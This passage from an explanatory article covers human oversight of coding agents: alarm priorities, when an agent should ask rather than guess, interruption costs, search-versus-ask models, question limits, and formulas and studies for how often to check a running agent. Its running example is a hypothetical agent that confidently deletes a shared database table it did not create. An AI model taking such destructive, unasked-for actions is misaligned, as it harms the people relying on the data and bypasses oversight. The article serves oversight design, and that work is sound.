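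If a migration takes 200 tool calls and 90 minutes, 10,000 calls correspond to 75 hours of work. The first filter alone would raise about 11 alerts an hour, just within the industrial limit, and both stages together would raise fewer than one an hour. But the benchmarks are meant for alarms that each deserve a response, and 99 percent of the first filter's alerts would be false, so staying within the limit doesn't make them worth reading.

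Industrial plants prioritize alarms by how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator must act. The usual target is about 5 percent high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. If most alarms are high priority, the label no longer helps the operator decide which to handle first.

Applied to a coding agent, the rule that every alarm needs an action would sort common events as follows:

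| Event | What the developer needs to do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails and the agent starts fixing it | Nothing | Record in the trace |
| The classifier blocks a command and the agent finds a safer way | Nothing | Record in the trace |
| Repeated blocks stop the agent from making progress | Allow the action or change the instructions | Medium-priority alert |
| The agent tries to delete a table it didn't create | Find out who uses the table | High-priority alert, with the command on hold |

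By this standard, people don't need to be notified of a blocked command when the agent has already recovered. A record of the block is still useful to someone investigating why the agent took an unusual approach or checking whether the classifier blocks too much.

The rule removes correct but useless alerts but not false ones, since a false alert about a deletion also requires the developer to investigate. Designers also can't copy every method from hospitals. Briefly delaying an alert is useful when a patient's heart rhythm may return to normal by itself, but a deleted table does not come back, so an alert about the deletion has to arrive before the command runs.

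## When should an agent interrupt a person to ask?

The alerts discussed so far come from a program that detects a possible problem. An agent can also interrupt because it lacks a fact or because it's unclear what the developer wants. In the migration, it might be unclear whether to keep each address in one field or split it into street, city and postcode. The agent can guess and carry on, or pause for a check-in with the developer. Asking reduces the risk of wasting work on a wrong guess, but it takes the developer away from something else.

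### Comparing a wrong guess with an interruption

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated whether to ask the user as a choice between expected utilities, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility.

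A simple rule follows from counting only the losses. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's guess is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *C* the cost of the interruption. Continuing costs nothing if the guess is right and *L* if it is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Asking costs *C* either way. The agent should therefore ask when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *C*/*L*

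Suppose it would take 40 minutes to redo the work if the agent chose the wrong address format, and a question takes 6 minutes of the developer's time. The confidence threshold for continuing without asking is 1 − 6/40, or 0.85. If the agent is 70 percent sure of its guess, continuing has an expected loss of 12 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 90 percent sure, the expected loss is 4 minutes, so it should continue.

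Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, matters when the action is optional, like deleting the leftover table. Suppose that leaving an unwanted table means 10 minutes of tidying later, deleting a needed one loses two hours, and a question still takes 6 minutes. The agent should leave the table alone if the probability that the developer wants it gone is below 0.60, ask if it is between 0.60 and 0.95, and delete the table only above 0.95. The range in which asking is best shrinks as interruptions take longer. If a question takes more than about 9 minutes, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should delete the table only if the probability is at least 0.92.

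The simple rule assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that the developer is available and will answer correctly. If the developer is right only 95 percent of the time, asking also carries a 5 percent risk of losing the 40 minutes, and the threshold in the address example falls from 0.85 to 0.80. If the developer is in a meeting, any harm from the delay also counts against asking.

The rule could fail in two ways for the deletion in the migration. The agent found no mention of the table, so it might be 97 percent sure that nobody uses it and delete it without asking. If it did ask, the developer might not know either that the finance team's program uses the table.

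### What an interruption costs

Applying the rule requires a value for *C*, and experiments have produced conflicting results about even the direction of some effects. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a human resources manager answering email. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, with questions about human resources in one set and about unrelated topics in the other.

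| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Stress, on a 20-point scale | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, on the same scale | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People finished a set of 12 emails faster when someone kept interrupting them with questions, and they made no more errors. Their emails were shorter, but by at most about 28 words across the whole set, which probably explains only part of the difference. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, and that this brought more stress, frustration and effort. Whether a question was related to the work made no clear difference to how long the emails took.

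*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, reports the opposite result for task time, which increased, and no effect on stress, pressure or flow. Both results may hold for the tasks in question. Mark's participants may have had little to reconstruct after an interruption, because a short email leaves little to remember. For the ask-or-continue rule, Mark's experiment is mainly a warning against measuring *C* in minutes alone, because task times didn't reflect most of what participants found unpleasant.

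An interruption can also last longer than it takes to answer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. On average, 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour interrupted their main tasks. When people switched to a message within 15 seconds of the alert, they typically did so after about two seconds, which left hardly any time to finish a thought or write a note. Iqbal and Horvitz also tracked what people did before returning to their task, because someone who leaves to answer a message may then open other programs. A developer who switches windows to answer an agent could also move on to other programs before returning.

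Programmers often take a while to start editing again after a break. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed activity logs from 85 programmers, covering nearly 10,000 work sessions separated by gaps of at least 15 minutes. In sessions with any editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10 percent of the time and took more than half an hour about 30 percent of the time. Where the logs recorded movement within files, programmers made their first edit without looking at other code only 7.5 percent of the time.

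These delays don't show how much time programmers lose to an interruption, because Parnin and Rugaber didn't know why any of the gaps occurred and had no uninterrupted programmers for comparison. A gap could be a phone call, lunch or a search for example code in a web browser, and the programmer might have come back to debug something or start a new task. People sometimes quote the delays as the effect of interruptions anyway. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, for example, reports that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after resuming from an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber do cite an earlier study of software companies by Solingen, in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption.

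Six minutes is therefore a reasonable guess for a developer between tasks, but probably too low for one concentrating on difficult code. If an interruption takes 15 minutes of the developer's time, the agent in the address example should ask only if it is less than 62.5 percent sure.

### Waiting for a break in the work

How disruptive an interruption is depends on what the developer is doing, so the agent can sometimes reduce the disruption by waiting. Iqbal and Horvitz cite experiments by Iqbal and Bailey in which people took longer to resume a task, and felt worse, if they were interrupted during a period of high mental workload. People have less to remember after finishing a subtask, so a developer who has just saved a working function can leave it more easily than one who is keeping track of three unfinished changes.

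Programmers may prefer to take breaks when they have finished a piece of code, which is one explanation Parnin and Rugaber offer for a pattern in their logs. The first edit after a break was in the same piece of code as the last edit before it in only 17 percent of the stretches they could check.

Horvitz designed LookOut to wait before offering help. He timed how long users took to turn to their calendars after opening a message, and found that longer messages kept them reading longer before they were ready for help, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait, and could also learn an individual user's timing.

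Waiting to ask is worthwhile if it saves more time than the delay wastes. Suppose a question would take 15 minutes of a developer's time now, but only 6 if the agent waits until the developer finishes the current function. Waiting saves the developer 9 minutes, and if the agent can write tests in the meantime, the delay may waste almost no time. If the question is about an irreversible command, the agent can hold the command and still wait for a better time to ask.

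McFarlane distinguished four ways to deliver an interruption, which apply to agents' questions as follows:

| Method | Who or what decides the timing | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Nobody; the message demands attention at once | A question takes over the screen |
| Negotiated | The person | A small badge shows a waiting question, which the developer opens when ready |
| Mediated | A go-between, such as software that estimates how busy the person is | A program holds the question until the developer commits a change |
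| Scheduled | An agreed timetable | Questions arrive together on the hour |

In an experiment published in 2002, McFarlane had 36 people play a computer game while a second task kept interrupting them. No method of interrupting was best on every measure. When people had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruptions promptly but made more mistakes in the game. When they could negotiate the timing, they did well overall but sometimes delayed the second task. McFarlane recommended negotiation unless small delays matter.

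Most of an agent's questions don't justify an interruption. A question about whether to split an address field, for example, can wait ten minutes, so a notification badge is enough. Interrupting immediately makes sense if a command is already running and doing damage. Questions delivered on a schedule are much like checks that the developer starts, because the developer can plan around both.

Developers also need help returning to their work after an interruption. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. Small visual cues also help. Parnin and Rugaber describe an experiment in which people took longer to resume a task if the researchers had moved the mouse pointer away from the last button the person had clicked. An agent's question should preserve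 more of these cues if it appears beside the developer's code instead of replacing it.

### Searching before asking

An agent that lacks a fact can often look for it instead of asking a person. The project's tests or an old bug report, for example, may show the intended behaviour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models how several agents that share one person choose between looking and asking.

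In the model, each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information. It can also submit a question, then keep working or searching while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model includes penalties for delay, searches, notifying the person and the time the person spends answering.

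Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the answer may not be in the records. Suppose the records have a 60 percent chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if they do. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21 percent, and after five it is about 2 percent.

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that when an agent has no other work left, the best policy depends on two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it asks a person, and the number after which it stops searching while it waits for an answer. The thresholds differ because the agent can avoid interrupting the person only until it asks.

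In one numerical example, when an agent should ask depends heavily on the notification cost, measured in periods of delay. At a cost of 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At a cost of 3 it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. While a question is pending, it should keep searching until five searches have failed, whatever the notification cost.

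An agent may do better to ask sooner if it has other work to do while it waits, and to search for the answer first if it doesn't. Asking early is also less of a burden if the agent can withdraw the question after finding the answer itself. In one example, being able to withdraw questions raised the probability that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 percent but slightly lowered the total burden, from 3.60 to 3.55. An agent that asks more often therefore isn't necessarily wasting the developer's time.

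When several agents share a person, answering one question delays the others. Suppose two agents can only wait for answers, and each period of delay loses 4 points for one and 1 point for the other. If the person is available half the time and answers the more urgent agent first, the other agent waits two extra periods on average and loses 2 more points. An agent that considers only its own task ignores this loss and asks too often.

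The best order for answering agents can also change when another agent joins. In an example with three agents, A is urgent but has a 75 percent chance of finding its answer on its own, B has a 10 percent chance and C has none. The person should answer A first if only A and B are waiting. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its answer, leaving the person free to help C. No score calculated for each task separately can produce both orders.

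Wang, Liu and Wang propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it did on average 0.07 percent worse than the best possible policy. Always asking, with the most urgent task first, did 31 percent worse, and searching once before asking did 43 percent worse. But when the person was always available, always asking came within about 6 percent of the best policy, so coordination matters most when the person is often busy.

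They also tested the method with language models doing purchasing tasks and a scripted person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method cost 11 percent less on average than a policy that ignored the delays between tasks. This is weak evidence by itself, because that setting had only ten sets of tasks with large differences between them, but the result is close to the 9 percent that their mathematical model predicted.

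The model assumes that every answer and successful search is correct, and its agents never act on a guess. It therefore complements Horvitz's approach, which covers guessing but not searching. In the migration, a search of the company's other projects would have found the finance team's program.

### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler approach is to set a fixed limit on how many questions the agent can ask per task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested such limits in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), using eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Other models played the users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Exchanges required by the task's rules, such as identity checks, did not count towards the limit.

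The researchers measured how much the agent's questions burdened the user's attention. Each question adds 1 unit of burden, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is not worth asking, for instance because the user has already answered it. A language model scored both additional amounts. Without a limit, agents asked 2.8 questions per session on average.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task score, out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
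|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 49.4 | 100% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |

An agent limited to one question keeps 86 percent of the total score but only half of what asking adds, because agents that asked nothing would already have earned most of that score. Whether reducing interruptions is worth the lower score depends on how much users value their attention. Limits were less suited to a set of research tasks, where users held more hidden information and limits of one to eight questions reduced the demands on users' attention by only 16 percent on average.

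The number of questions an agent asks only partly measures how much they burden a person. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When one conversation had more questions, they judged its questions more burdensome in 91 percent of their answers, but judged the whole conversation more tiring in only 62.5 percent. When both had the same number of questions, a measure of the attention they required identified the more tiring conversation 75 percent of the time. Most of that accuracy came from whether the questions were worth asking, and their length predicted little. The annotators were reading transcripts, though, and people whose own work had been interrupted might judge differently.

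Some models gained much more from asking questions than others. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and scored 31.9 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent. Having an agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced it by a further 13 percent under the same limits. Without that record, the check made results slightly worse.

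Limiting the number of questions a coding agent can ask could be dangerous if the limit applies to every question. An agent allowed two questions could use both on address formats and then be unable to ask before a deletion. Confirmations of destructive actions should be exempt, much as identity checks were in the experiment.

### Asking after repeated failures

Some agents ask for help only after failing several times. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in the video game Minecraft. The agent counted a step as failed if it took too long, and asked a person for help after more than three failures in a row. Ten experienced players provided the help. On hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10 percent of the time alone and 82 percent with help, which took an average of 79 seconds of the player's time per task.

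How many failures to allow before the agent asked an expert for help depended on the task. For a stone pickaxe, which takes many steps to make, raising the limit from one failure to three reduced the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30 percent to 10 percent, but success fell sharply beyond three. For a wooden sword, the agent still succeeded every time with a limit of five. The way the agent asked also mattered. When experts received only a log of its actions, they spent 310 seconds on each hard task and the agent succeeded 68 percent of the time.

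A rule that counts failures is easy to build because it needs no probabilities. Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar rule when it brings back permission prompts after three blocked actions in a row. But this kind of rule only detects when an agent is stuck. A command that deletes the finance team's table can work the first time, so the count stays at zero. The clarification model also counts failures, but it sets the limit based on the chance that another search will succeed and the burden of asking, so the limit changes with the task and the person's availability.

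### When the agent's confidence is wrong

Horvitz's approach is hard to apply in practice, mainly because the agent needs a reliable value for *p*. An agent's confidence is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the guesses it rates as 90 percent certain are right. Suppose an agent reports 95 percent confidence in the address format, but guesses like this one are right only 75 percent of the time. It continues because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.85, and it loses 10 minutes on average when asking would have lost 6. An underconfident agent would instead ask when it should continue.

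Small errors near the threshold do little harm. If the true probability is 0.83 and the agent estimates 0.87, it wrongly continues, but on average it loses only 0.8 minutes more than it would by asking. In the clarification model, wrong estimates of how often searches succeed or how often the person is available raised the average excess loss from 0.10 percent to at most 0.74 percent, although the worst single case reached 10 percent. The agents in that model never acted on a wrong guess, so the result provides little evidence about overconfident agents that do.

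Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a question's value is hard to estimate. They tested a rule that compared a question's estimated information value with the burden of asking, much as Horvitz proposed. The rule did not reduce the burden on attention. In a follow-up with three models and the same limit on questions, agents using the rule chose less valuable questions than agents with only the limit, and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same burden. The study tested one version of the rule, and poor calibration may not be the only reason it failed.

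An agent's calibration is hardest to check for decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. If a mistake would waste 1,000 minutes and a question takes 6, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.4 percent sure. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time isn't reliable enough to skip the question, but it has a 37 percent chance of making 100 such decisions without an error. A developer would need records of many hundreds of similar decisions to distinguish it from an agent that is reliable enough, and some wrong guesses go unnoticed.

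For destructive actions, it is therefore safer to base the decision on the possible loss and require the agent to ask, however confident it is. For less harmful mistakes, developers can set the threshold themselves and adjust it when the agent asks too much or too little, as Horvitz let LookOut's users do. Neither approach helps the agent recognize when its evidence is incomplete. In the migration, searching the same project ten more times might make the agent more confident that nobody used the table, but it would not make the guess more likely to be right.

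## How often should a person check a running agent?

An agent can ask which address format the developer wants, but it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, so the developer also needs to start or schedule checks of its work. Watching the whole session works poorly because the longer people watch, the more often they miss rare events. Checking too often uses up the time the agent was meant to save, but if checks are too far apart, the agent can build an hour of work on a mistake.

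### How often people look at instruments

Engineers first studied this problem in people monitoring several instruments. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller*, pointed out that the eyes can fixate on only one place at a time, so someone monitoring a panel takes a series of samples. He used the sampling theorem from communication theory to predict how often a person should look at each instrument. If a signal contains no frequency above *W* cycles a second, an observer can reconstruct it from 2*W* evenly spaced samples a second. A pointer whose fastest movement is one full swing every ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds.

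Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key when a pointer crossed a threshold. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44*W* times a second, where *W* is the bandwidth of the dial's signal in hertz. This is close to the rate of 2*W* that the sampling theorem requires. In later experiments with six dials, some of them very slow, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61*W*, which is more than three times the required rate for the slowest dial and about half the required rate for the fastest.

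Checking at the rate the theorem gives takes practice. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, notes that a beginner may just look at the dials in clockwise order. He adds that keeping track of when to look next is extra work for the operator. A developer can use a timer for this.

The sampling theorem doesn't determine how often a developer should check an agent. It applies to signals that change smoothly, such as the position of a pointer on a dial, which an observer can work out between two looks. An agent's work can change abruptly, and a database table can disappear between checks without warning. The theorem also doesn't account for the time and attention each check takes.

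### Including the cost of a look

*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) weighs gains and losses to specify how long a supervisor should wait between samples. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information they have. The procedure uses Bayesian preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before anyone collects it. The supervisor considers what a sample might reveal, how likely each possibility is and how much it would improve the next decision. A sample has no value if it couldn't change any decision.

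People don't necessarily choose the best interval between checks. *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and were penalized for each sample and for the square of each error. They tended to avoid long intervals even when long intervals were best. Developers with other work to do may check too rarely. Those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored a run at all, though most of their tasks were short.

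### A formula for the interval

A simple formula gives the best interval between checks if faults occur at a constant average rate, each fault keeps causing rework until someone finds it, and every check finds any fault that is present.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Minutes between checks | To be chosen |
| *c* | Minutes of the developer's time per check | 3 |
| λ | Average number of faults per minute | 1/120 |
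| *k* | Minutes of rework for each minute a fault goes undetected | 1 |

Checking costs *c*/*T* per minute of the agent's work. A fault is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so it goes undetected for *T*/2 minutes on average and causes *kT*/2 minutes of rework. With λ faults a minute, the total cost per minute is:

*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*k*/2, equals zero. That gives the best interval:

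*T*\* = √(2*c*/(λ*k*))

In the example, *T*\* is √(2 × 3 × 120), or about 27 minutes. If faults are ten times rarer, *T*\* only roughly triples, to about 85 minutes, because it grows with the square root of the time between faults.

| Minutes between checks | Checking, per hour | Rework, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 min | 2.5 min | 20.5 min |
| 27 | 6.7 min | 6.7 min | 13.4 min |
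| 60 | 3.0 min | 15.0 min | 18.0 min |
| 90 | 2.0 min | 22.5 min | 24.5 min |

The developer doesn't need to find the best interval exactly, because doubling or halving it raises the total time lost by only 25 percent. In the 90-minute migration, the developer loses about 20 minutes in total whether they check every 30 minutes or every 22.5 minutes.

What *c* includes matters more. If the amount to read grows in proportion to the interval, reading takes the same time per minute of the agent's work whatever the interval. Only the fixed part of a check then belongs in *c*, such as opening the trace and remembering what the agent was doing. If that takes one of the 3 minutes, the best interval is about 15 minutes. But if a check takes 3 minutes and the developer also loses 6 minutes switching from other work, *c* is 9 and the best interval is about 46 minutes.

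The interval also depends on how much work a fault spoils. If the agent has to go back to the last check and redo everything since, the average loss is *kT* instead of *kT*/2, and the best interval in the original example falls to about 19 minutes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this type for agents that return to a saved point after a failed check. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the paper's forecasts identified the most efficient interval at every level of checking overhead tried. However, a program did the checking, so the tests didn't measure how well people would do it.

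### When a check can miss the fault

People don't find every fault they look for. Suppose each check finds an existing fault with probability *d*. Finding it then takes 1/*d* checks on average, a result that Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, use for factory inspections. The first check comes *T*/2 minutes after the fault on average, and each further check adds *T* minutes. The fault therefore goes undetected for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) minutes, and the best interval becomes:

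*T*\* = √(*c*/(λ*k*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

If each 3-minute check finds a fault only half the time, the best interval falls from 27 minutes to about 15. Even at that interval, checking and rework take 23 minutes an hour instead of 13. Checking more carefully may be better than checking more often. In this example, a check that found every fault would save time overall if it took less than 9 minutes.

The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. But a developer who reads "removed unused table" in a summary and sees nothing wrong will probably miss the fault the next time too. Asking the finance team about the table would help more than rereading the summary.

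Deeb and Hryniewicz also assume that a fault remains until someone corrects it. That is often untrue of a coding agent, which may notice a failing test and repair its own code. The fault rate in the formula should therefore include only faults the agent wouldn't fix itself.

### When the fault rate or the cost changes

Faults may cluster in one part of a session. Suppose the migration still averages one fault per 120 minutes, but all the faults occur in the 30 minutes when the agent works on the shared database. The rate during that half-hour is one per 40 minutes, so the developer should check about every 15 minutes then and not at all otherwise. The developer would lose about 12 minutes per session instead of 20, but would have to know where the faults cluster.

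Often the developer doesn't know the fault rate either. For ordinary mistakes a rough guess is good enough, since a guess that is off by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two. But a developer who never discovers half the faults will think faults are half as common as they are, and will make the interval about 40 percent longer. A developer who misses that many faults should instead check more often or more carefully.

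A run of good sessions is also limited evidence that faults are rare. Thirty 90-minute sessions without a fault are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate as high as one fault per 900 minutes. At that rate, if each check takes 3 minutes, the best interval between checks is about 73 minutes. A new model or an unfamiliar project could make the old estimate wrong.

The rework a fault causes can grow faster than the time it goes undetected, because the agent builds new work on top of it. This makes long gaps between checks much harder to justify. Suppose 30 undetected minutes cause 30 minutes of rework, but 60 cause 120. With one fault per 120 minutes, the best interval between checks is 25 minutes, compared with 27 if rework grew in proportion to undetected time. If faults are ten times rarer, the best interval is about 55 minutes instead of 85.

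### Actions that can't be undone

The formula assumes that finding a fault sooner reduces the damage. When the agent deletes a table for good, the full loss occurs at once. If such actions happen μ times a minute and each causes a loss of *H*, the cost per minute is:

*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2 + μ*H*

The last term doesn't contain *T*, so changing the interval can't reduce it. Even a check one minute after the deletion comes too late. If the command runs one second after it appears in the trace, a developer who looks every minute has a 1 in 60 chance of looking during that second.

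Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, with the command on hold until the developer decides. This is worthwhile when:

*q* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *q* is the probability that the action is harmful and *d* is the probability that the developer would recognize the harm. Suppose the check takes 3 minutes and *d* is 0.5. If restoring the table from a backup takes two hours, the check is worthwhile when there is more than a 5 percent chance that the deletion is harmful. If there is no backup and the loss is equivalent to 100 hours of work, a chance above 0.1 percent is enough. But if the developer can't tell who uses the table, *d* is close to zero and the check achieves little.

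The software could also make deletion reversible by moving deleted tables to a holding area for a week, so that a person who checks later could still restore them. In the migration, the person would have to check before the finance team's program runs at night, since restoring the table the next morning wouldn't undo a failed report.

### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, based a scheduling model on how people actually check agents. They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks each, such as booking travel, editing images and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually followed the same sequence:

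1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screen with the result they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If something looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, moved on to diagnosis in 35 and corrected an error in 33. In five trials they failed to identify an error. Three of these involved a cooking game, in which participants expected the agent to correct itself later and so overlooked its first mistake.

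The agents' most common error was a mismatch between the action they listed and the one they carried out. In one case the list gave a start date of July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9, so someone who read only the list would have missed the mismatch.

Seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Six also said that being able to take control at any time left them unsure when to look.

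### A schedule based on expected time

Zhou and colleagues model a task as a series of steps, each with its own probability of success. They count every step after the first error as wrong. A successful check confirms all the steps so far, so the user never needs to search them again.

For each possible next check, the model adds up:

- the time needed to confirm the result
- the time needed to diagnose, correct and redo the work, weighted by the probability that the first error is at each step
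- the expected time needed to finish the task afterwards

The calculation starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each earlier step, it finds the next check that gives the lowest expected total time. If the agent changes its plan, the software can rerun the calculation on the remaining steps.

In a hypothetical 12-step image-editing task, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. If the agent makes its first error in step 3 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps, which takes 100 seconds. With extra checks after steps 4 and 8, it redoes only two steps, which takes 20 seconds. The extra checks take 20 seconds and save 80 seconds of redoing. If the first error is in step 12, the agent redoes one step either way, and the extra checks save only 24 seconds of inspecting steps to find the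 error.

In simulations of a 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70 percent chance of success or less. At 99 percent, it used only the final check. That result doesn't extend to much longer sessions, because an agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each of the migration's 200 tool calls right has an 87 percent chance of making at least one error.

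Zhou and colleagues also found that their schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency, which suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions. The simulations used the model's assumptions, though, so its schedule had an advantage.

The model can start with a cautious estimate of each step's success rate and raise it as the agent succeeds. Suppose the starting estimate is 90 percent and counts as much as ten earlier attempts. After 20 successes and no failures, the estimate becomes 29/30, or about 97 percent. But if some of those successes were undetected errors, the estimate will be too high and the checks too far apart.

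### What the 48-person study found

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks, once with the scheduled checks and once with only a final check. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted its errors.

| Task | Final check only | With scheduled checks | Reduction |
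|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 8 steps | 272.9 seconds | 225.3 seconds | 17.4% |
| Image editing, 12 steps | 233.3 seconds | 215.9 seconds | 7.5% |
| Cooking game, 16 steps | 313.5 seconds | 264.5 seconds | 15.6% |
| All tasks | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds | 13.54% |

Intermediate checks saved time mainly when the error came early. They reduced completion time by about 29 percent for early errors and 2 percent for errors in the middle, and increased it by 4.5 percent for late ones. Each check took 38 percent less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

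The study shows that a few well-timed checks can be better than one final check when errors are common. The time saved in ordinary use is probably smaller than the study found, because the paired trials all contained an error. At the success rates the researchers gave the agent, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and extra checks only add time to those runs. Each person also did one error-free trial, but only so that they wouldn't expect an error every time.

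The participants also had no other work to interrupt. While the agent ran, their screen showed a message saying it was working. The lack of other work may help explain why 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. Each check would disrupt a developer more if they had to leave other code to respond. They would also gain less from a shorter run, since 78 percent of the time measured was the agent's execution time, which they could spend on something else.

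None of the study's tasks involved writing code. The researchers could clearly classify each result as right or wrong, whereas code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. No group in the study checked at fixed intervals or natural milestones, so it can't show whether the calculated schedule is better for people than a simple rule. The only downside Zhou and colleagues counted was time, and they suggested that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

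### Fixed intervals, milestones and events

A developer can schedule checks by the clock, tie them to stages of the work or let events trigger them.

| Method | Example in the migration | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Every 30 minutes | Limits how long a fault can go unchecked | May come in the middle of unfinished work |
| Milestone | When the script first works on the copy | Gives the developer a complete piece of work to judge | An agent that is stuck may never reach it |
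| Event | When the same test fails three times | Directs attention to likely trouble | Misses faults that trigger no event |

Fixed intervals are easy to plan around, and Moray cites evidence that people use regular intervals more efficiently than irregular ones in at least some tasks. But fixed check times don't depend on the agent's progress, so a person who checks at minute 30 may find a half-edited script and tests failing because of problems the agent is already fixing.

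Milestones avoid this problem and were the most popular choice in the survey for Hedwig, the prototype that learns when to ask for approval. They may also make checks easier, because the developer can compare a finished script and its test results with the plan. The results for early errors suggest that early milestones are especially useful when the agent may have misunderstood the task. A time limit, such as a check after 30 minutes if the agent hasn't reached the next milestone, would catch an agent that is stuck.

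Checks triggered by events are closest to how people watch instruments. Eisma and colleagues repeated Senders' six-dial experiment with 86 students, tracking their eyes during seven 90-second videos. The students looked at a dial partly in response to the angle and speed of its pointer, not at fixed intervals. Their looks also matched the sampling theorem better when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where seeing them took less effort. A developer may similarly check an agent more often if its test results are visible beside their own work than if they have to open another window.

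Software can watch continuously for possible signs of a fault, such as a repeated test failure, an unexpectedly large edit or the agent's first connection to the shared database. If these signs reveal three-quarters of faults immediately, the faults left for routine checks to find occur a quarter as often, and the best interval between checks doubles from 27 minutes to about 54. However, the developer also has to spend time on false alarms.

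The remaining faults look like normal activity, so the software doesn't flag them and routine checks are still necessary. For the migration, a person could reasonably check when the script first works on the copy, again before it changes the shared database, and at least every 30 minutes or so throughout. None of these checks would reliably come before the deletion in minute 55, so the software should also hold any command that deletes existing data.

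## How many agents can one person supervise?

A developer who checks the migration every 30 minutes can start a second agent on another task between checks. Each additional agent brings more questions to answer, more results to read and another task to remember. Robotics researchers ran into this problem when they tried to let one operator run several robots. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots, or agents, that one person can keep usefully at work.

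### Neglect time and interaction time

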